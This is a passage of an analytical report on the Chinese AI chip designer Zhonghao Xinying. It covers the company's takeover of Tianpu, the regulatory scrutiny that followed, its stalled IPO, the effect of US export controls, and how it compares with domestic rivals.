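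Tianpu's shares began to climb before the deal became public, rising by the daily limit on 25 and 28 July, so the exchange asked whether someone had leaked the plan. CSC Financial dates the first talks to 1 August and found no leak. But Hainan Xinfan was registered on 28 July, four days before those talks. Yanggong may have set it up for another purpose or before he had chosen a target, but CSC Financial does not explain the date.

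Four people on the insider register, or married to someone on it, had traded Tianpu shares in the previous six months. Two made tiny trades. The others were an indirect shareholder of Zhonghao Xinying and his wife, who bought about 970,000 yuan of shares between 30 July and 6 August. The couple said they knew nothing of the deal at the time, and the husband learned of it at a shareholders' meeting on 19 August. CSC Financial concluded that none of the trades was insider dealing, provided that the statements and records it had received were accurate. All four handed their gains to Tianpu.

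The exchange halted trading in Tianpu's shares for checks on 30 December 2025. On 9 January 2026 National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported that the China Securities Regulatory Commission had opened an investigation into Tianpu, whose shares, according to the headline, had risen 16-fold in a year. The regulator suspects that Tianpu left important information out of a notice about unusual trading in its shares, but what it suspects was omitted is not public. The investigation does not cover Zhonghao Xinying, although Yanggong has run both companies since December 2025.

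The investigation was still open on 18 November 2026, when Tianpu announced the end of another trading halt, according to Yicai's *天普股份：股票将于明日开市起复牌* (第一财经, 2026). No outcome appears to have been published since. The shares fell sharply in late June, then rose by 55% in the five trading days to 13 November, when they were 177% above their pre-deal price. That works out at about 74 yuan, roughly half the price a year earlier.

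### A backdoor listing?

Many investors evidently expected Zhonghao Xinying to move its chip business into Tianpu and so reach the stock market without an initial public offering (IPO) of its own. The companies have repeatedly denied any such plan.

They gave other reasons for the deal. You was 62, his children lived abroad and did not want to take over, and demand for petrol-car parts was shrinking. CSC Financial said Yanggong valued Tianpu's customers, which include Geely and FAW, its car-industry certificates, and its status as a listed company with easier access to finance. The exchange had pointed out how little the two businesses had in common and asked whether Yanggong could run a car-parts maker. CSC Financial replied that he had built up a fast-growing company and would steer Tianpu towards electric vehicles.

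You's reasons for selling are more convincing than the buyers' reasons for buying, because the price of 23.98 yuan a share was 97 times Tianpu's 2024 earnings. A company that sells servers to data centres has little obvious use for certificates for rubber hoses, so the stock-market listing is left as the most valuable item on Yanggong's list. However, a listed company can be useful for raising money or making acquisitions even if the chip business never moves into it.

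The denials are specific. In 每日经济新闻's *天普股份：未来36个月内，中昊芯英不存在通过上市公司借壳上市的计划或安排* (2026), Tianpu states that:

- Zhonghao Xinying has no plan for a backdoor listing through Tianpu in the next 36 months
- Tianpu has no plans for an AI business and no AI technology or research staff
- the two companies have signed no framework agreement to cooperate

In November 2026 Tianpu repeated that Zhonghao Xinying had no plan to transfer assets to it, though the companies could change their plans. Under Chinese rules, a listed company that buys large assets from its new owner within 36 months of a change of control must meet roughly the standards of an IPO. For Tianpu that period ends in December 2028.

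A backdoor listing before then would therefore save little regulatory work, and at recent prices it would be expensive for Zhonghao Xinying's owners. Tianpu is worth 9.9 billion yuan at 74 yuan a share, while the latest planned funding round values Zhonghao Xinying at 5.0 billion yuan before the new money. If Tianpu bought Zhonghao Xinying with new shares at those values, Zhonghao Xinying's owners would receive only a third of the combined business. Their share would be larger if Tianpu's share price fell or Zhonghao Xinying's valuation rose.

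The stated reasons do not explain why Tianpu's cash rose from 89 million yuan at the start of 2025 to 1.02 billion at the end, or why its "other payables" reached 852 million. Tianpu's first-quarter report mentions interest on a loan from its parent, Tianpu Holding, and the 6.4 million yuan of interest for the quarter fits a loan of 850 million at 3% a year. Some of the buyers' capital therefore seems to have passed through the parent to Tianpu, which still held most of it as cash in March 2026. Tianpu earned only 0.4 million in interest that quarter. It may be planning an acquisition or a new factory, but it has announced neither.

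The loan is already hurting Tianpu's results. The company lost 15.9 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue fell by 8%. If the interest on the loan stayed the same, it came to about 19 million yuan over those months, more than the whole loss. The interest could also cost You money, because he promised to make up any annual loss in the existing business from 2025 to 2027. As CSC Financial describes it, the agreement excludes the results of new businesses but does not mention interest on loans from the parent.

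### The company's own IPO

Zhonghao Xinying had started work on a separate listing by September 2025. Its first visible step was to convert from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company, which an A-share IPO requires. The conversion was under way in November 2025 and still unfinished at the end of June 2026. A month later, Tianpu announced Zhonghao Xinying's new name in *关于控股股东一致行动人变更名称的公告* (天普股份, 2026) and told investors that the conversion was complete.

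The usual next step is "tutoring", in which a securities firm prepares the company for being publicly traded and registers the process with the local securities regulator. This can follow within months of conversion. Cai Ding (蔡鼎, 2026), in *纵慧芯光启动A股IPO辅导*, reports that the laser-chip maker Zonghui Xinguang completed its conversion in July 2026, signed a tutoring agreement in October and registered it on 4 November.

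Zhonghao Xinying does not appear to have reached that stage. On 18 November Tianpu said only that the chip company's IPO work was "progressing steadily". As of early December 2026 there was no public sign of a tutoring registration, a chosen exchange or a prospectus. Tutoring normally takes at least three months, and the exchange and the regulator must then review the application, so the company cannot list by 31 December. Investors who kept their listing clause can ask for their money back from the start of 2027, unless they agree to an extension.

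An application would also bring up some of the issues Cai raises about Zonghui Xinguang. That company's founders control 30.3% of its shares, which Cai considers close to the usual minimum for stable control, and some of its big customers are also shareholders. Yanggong will control a similar share of Zhonghao Xinying after the planned funding round. If it then issued new shares equal to a quarter of its enlarged capital, his share of the votes would fall to about 23%. Reviewers would probably ask about Aibulu's role in the Shangrao computing centre and the collapse in revenue in 2026.

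## Where the company stands in China's replacement of American AI chips

US export controls help Zhonghao Xinying by keeping Nvidia's best chips from its potential customers. They also hurt it by limiting which memory it can buy and which foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, may work for it.

### The American rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in TFLOPS, without sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800.

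| Date | Buying Nvidia chips | Making Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 blocked; Nvidia offers versions with slower links between chips | foreign foundries need a licence for chips over the limits |
| October 2023 | those versions blocked too; Nvidia designs the weaker H20 | limits now also cover computing power per square millimetre |
| December 2024 | – | high-bandwidth memory needs a licence |
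| January 2025 | – | foundries must presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers are over the limits |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence; the US allows sales again that summer | – |
| December 2025 | US agrees to sales of the much faster H200 | – |
| November 2026 | limits on renting chips abroad | fewer ways for foundries to overcome the presumption |

The limits apply to foreign factories because BIS claims authority over chips made with American tools or software, which every leading foundry uses. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea therefore need a US licence to make a chip above the limits for a Chinese company. The rules also cover SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

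Many Chinese companies got round the limits on sales by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

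### Nvidia's sales and Beijing's own limits

How good Xuyu has to be depends on which Nvidia chips Chinese customers can get. The H20's 16-bit peak is 148 TFLOPS, a sixth of what Zhonghao Xinying states for Xuyu, according to *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (燧原科技, 2026), in which the rival chip designer Enflame answers the Shanghai exchange's questions about its planned listing. But the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than an H100, which makes it good at generating answers token by token. The H200 reaches 989 TFLOPS and reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so Xuyu is slightly behind it even on peak speed.

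In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of every sale. By May 2026 the US had licensed about ten firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Beijing then held up the orders, because every purchase needs approval from its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

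Beijing restricted purchases of H200s to encourage self-sufficiency, but relented because its AI companies were short of chips for training. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported in July that selected companies could buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not suffice. Analysts told Feng that this would give domestic chipmakers more time. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their American licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wants most of those chips kept in Hong Kong.

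American policy has also been inconsistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster in the months before his bureau tightened the rules on renting. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

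### Who makes Chana and Xuyu

Zhonghao Xinying has no factory and has not named the foundries it uses. The only process figure published for either chip appears to be the 12 nm that TrendForce reports for Chana. According to JRJ, Yanggong said in July 2026 that Xuyu's manufacture had been "localised" in China, but he named no foundry, process or packaging firm. The company does not appear to have said who supplies its memory or whether Xuyu uses HBM. In its publicity, it emphasises larger on-chip caches, which reduce the need for external memory but cannot hold a large model.

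US export rules make it plausible that Xuyu is made in China. At 896 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the chip has a TPP of 14,336, three times the limit. If its stated peak includes sparsity, the figure is 7,168, still above the limit. TSMC or Samsung would need a licence to make it and would be unlikely to get one, although the US government lets Nvidia sell China the slightly faster H200. The most likely manufacturer is SMIC, China's largest foundry, but no public document connects it with the chip.

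Chana's estimated peak of 299 TFLOPS gives a TPP of about 4,780, almost exactly at the limit. The estimate is too rough to tell whether Chana exceeds it, but a foreign foundry might have been able to make the chip legally in early 2023. The density limit of October 2023 and the presumption of January 2025 would have made foreign production harder. If a foreign foundry did make Chana, Zhonghao Xinying had to move to a Chinese one for Xuyu, which could explain some of the three years between the chips.

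The company calls its chips "fully self-developed". Fu says this covers the circuit blocks, instruction set, system software and library of basic operations. Yanggong adds that nothing in Xuyu's software, from firmware upwards, depends on foreign closed-source programs. These claims don't cover the foundry's machines, the memory chips or the circuit-layout software, a field that American companies dominate.

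A company that designs its own chips can still depend on others to make them. Like Zhonghao Xinying, Enflame describes a complete in-house design, from the instruction set to the software, but it tells the exchange that it depends on foreign suppliers for some key materials and services. It says that wafers are scarce, memory prices are rising and Chinese suppliers still need to improve their technology and yields (the share of chips that work). Designers also have to pay foundries in advance to reserve capacity, which is harder for Zhonghao Xinying after the Tianpu takeover.

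Another legal risk is the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Huawei, Hygon, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren are on it. Zhonghao Xinying probably is not, since press reports and the company's own statements do not appear to mention a listing, but this is weak evidence. The US government can add companies at any time. In January 2025 it added Sophgo, a Beijing company that also calls its chips TPUs, after a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor.

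### How big the company is

China's data centres took about 4 million AI cards in 2025, according to Enflame, which cites the market researcher IDC. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million of them, or 55%, and Chinese companies supplied 41%. Huawei sold the most of any Chinese company. Enflame sold 66,000, or 1.7%. Zhonghao Xinying does not publish its shipments, so revenue is the only measure on which it can be directly compared with its rivals. The rivals' revenue and profit in this table come from Enflame.

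| Company | Type of AI chip | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | 2025 net profit | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | specialised | no separate figure | – | unlisted |
| Hygon | GPU | no separate figure | – | Shanghai, 2022 |
| Cambricon | specialised | 6,497 | 2,058 | Shanghai, 2020 |
| MetaX | GPU | 1,644 | −789 | Shanghai, 2025 |
| Moore Threads | GPU | 1,506 | not given | Shanghai, 2025 |
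| Biren | GPU | 1,035 | −16,493 | Hong Kong, 2026 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | GPU | 1,034 | −1,004 | Hong Kong, 2026 |
| Enflame | specialised | 990 | −1,164 | applied in Shanghai |
| Zhonghao Xinying | specialised (TPU) | 877 | 133 | preparing to apply |

Zhonghao Xinying's revenue was 89% of Enflame's and 13% of Cambricon's. It is one of only two companies in the table that reported a profit. Biren's loss was 16 times its revenue, probably mostly because of how it accounts for its investors' shares. But MetaX, Iluvatar and Enflame, which are similar in size to Zhonghao Xinying or somewhat larger, also lost large sums. Zhonghao Xinying must either have much higher margins than they do or spend far less on development.

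Zhonghao Xinying has a tiny share of the Chinese AI chip market. Enflame gives several estimates of the market's value in 2025, from 251 to 378 billion yuan, which put Zhonghao Xinying's share between 0.23% and 0.35%. Its share of cards sold is harder to estimate. Enflame took in about 15,000 yuan per card, and at that price Zhonghao Xinying's revenue would equal 58,000 cards. The real number is probably much lower, because Zhonghao Xinying sells whole servers and its chips are also meant for training, whereas Enflame sells mostly inference cards. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, a rate at which it takes in Zhonghao Xinying's annual revenue in about two and a half hours.

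Internet companies, chiefly ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, account for 53% of Chinese spending on AI cards, and few Chinese designers have become large suppliers to them. Telecoms operators, government bodies and other businesses make up the rest. Enflame says that these customers buy project by project and are less likely to order again. It also says that one unnamed rival, whose description fits Huawei, dominates the market. Nearly all of Zhonghao Xinying's known customers are in this second group, which would help explain why its revenue varies so much.

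### The case for specialised chips

In the first half of 2026, Chinese data centres received more specialised chips than GPUs for the first time (1.016 million against 991,000), according to IDC figures in a November 2026 article on CNFOL. Shipments of specialised chips grew almost 80% in a year. The article, which largely repeats Zhonghao Xinying's publicity, presents these figures as support for TPUs. But the category includes chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin, and the article gives no figure for TPUs alone.

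The economic argument for TPU-style chips is about inference, because a company that runs the same few models for millions of users gains little from a GPU's flexibility. Yanggong told JRJ that a TPU runs large models faster and with less energy than a GPU of the same size, cost and manufacturing process. He referred to many tests but gave no results. Nvidia's advanced chips are made with better processes than Chinese designers can use, so this advantage, if real, would help Zhonghao Xinying more against Chinese GPU makers such as MetaX and Moore Threads than against Nvidia's H200.

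Yanggong also estimates that computing for an AI agent abroad costs $5 to $10 per user per day, and he wants to cut that to $0.50. He expects each generation of chips to offer two to four times the value for money of the last. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take two to four generations, and his first two chips came out three years apart.

Google provides the best evidence that TPU-style chips work. It trained its Gemini 3 models on TPUs and has begun to supply the chips directly to Anthropic and Meta, according to the article that Nenni reposted. Both are demanding customers with access to Nvidia's best products. Enflame also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that specialised chips will rise from 36% of worldwide shipments in 2024 to 45% in 2027. However, Google combines its design with TSMC's advanced processes, HBM and software that it has developed for more than a decade. Its success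 shows that a TPU can compete with a GPU when the manufacturing is equally good, but Zhonghao Xinying does not have access to manufacturing of that quality.

Sophgo, another Chinese company, has sold chips it calls TPUs for years, mostly for smaller inference jobs. Zhonghao Xinying's claim that it is the only Chinese company producing such chips in volume therefore depends on the qualifiers "high-performance" and "fully self-developed". Chen reports in *China's TPU upstarts take aim at US AI chip dominance* that industry observers expect several more Chinese TPU companies. Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up, has instead stacked memory on top of the processor to get more speed from older manufacturing processes, according to China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026).

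### The case against

Nvidia's main defence is CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. Enflame, which has chosen not to copy CUDA, says CUDA has 20 years of development behind it, more than 4 million developers and support for over 4,000 models. A company that switches from Nvidia to another maker's chips has to adapt its programs and often rewrite parts of them to make them run fast.

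This barrier is now lower for inference. Enflame says Chinese developers have settled on about ten main models, all based on the Transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), so a chipmaker has far fewer programs to adapt. It also says one person can move a moderately complex CUDA application in a day. Enflame has a commercial interest in that estimate, which applies to finished applications. Nvidia's lead is much larger for researchers who invent new models, who need tools that work on the first try.

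Model designs can also change faster than chips. Enflame designed its second generation for the image and language models of its time. After ChatGPT's success, customers wanted chips for large Transformers, with more memory and denser computing power, and in 2023 Enflame wrote off 126 million yuan of unsold inventory. The company argues that another shift like that is much less likely now. But Yanggong estimates that a new AI chip takes five to six years to get from early simulation to large-scale sales, so a designer starting today has to guess what models will look like in 2031 or 2032.

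Small production runs raise the cost per chip, because designing a chip costs much the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million. Enflame still lost 1.16 billion yuan in a year when it sold 66,000 cards. Yanggong himself warns that investors overestimate how quickly AI chips reach the market. He expects the software to need three to five years to mature, and says the industry's two main tests are good software and stable volume production on advanced processes.

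### Do the controls help or hold back such companies?

John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as protection for America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Others in Congress want to go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes bills that would let Congress review chip licences and force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has long argued that the controls hand the Chinese market to local rivals, and he told investors that Nvidia's share there had fallen from 95% to zero. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025, so the fall may have come late or the two figures may measure different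 things.

The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Limits on selling finished chips to China create demand for Chinese ones, while limits on foundries, memory and chipmaking machines reduce how many chips China can make and how good they are. In principle, Washington could drop the limits on chip sales and keep the limits on manufacturing. Nvidia would then compete for every order, and Chinese designers would still have to manage with worse factories. Washington's decision on the H200 was a step in that direction.

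Easing American controls might not win the market back for Nvidia, because China blocked most H200 purchases for months after Washington allowed them. Telecoms operators, banks and state-owned companies also have their own requirements to buy Chinese technology, and Yanggong says Xuyu meets them. Demand from these customers would probably last at least some years after American controls ended. But Beijing might not have pushed self-sufficiency so hard if it had not learned from the controls how easily the supply could stop.

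Zhonghao Xinying's revenue grew from 82 million yuan in 2022 to 877 million in 2025, while Washington was tightening its export controls. This growth is consistent with the controls having created a protected market. But AI spending rose steeply everywhere in those years, and the company had no chip in mass production before 2023, so its revenue might have grown quickly even without the controls.

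The 2026 figures fit less well with the idea that protection is enough. Hardly any H200s entered China in the first half of the year, and customers bought a record number of specialised chips. Yet the company's revenue for the first nine months was only 22.6 million yuan, enough to buy about 1,500 cards at Enflame's average price. The Hangzhou cluster of about a thousand chips, completed in July, almost certainly cost more than that, so the company has probably recorded most of that sale in another period.

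Weak demand or a shortage of manufacturing capacity could have caused the collapse. A shortage would support the view that the controls hold such companies back. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many chips the company ordered from its foundry, how many worked and how many orders it could not fill, none of which it has published.
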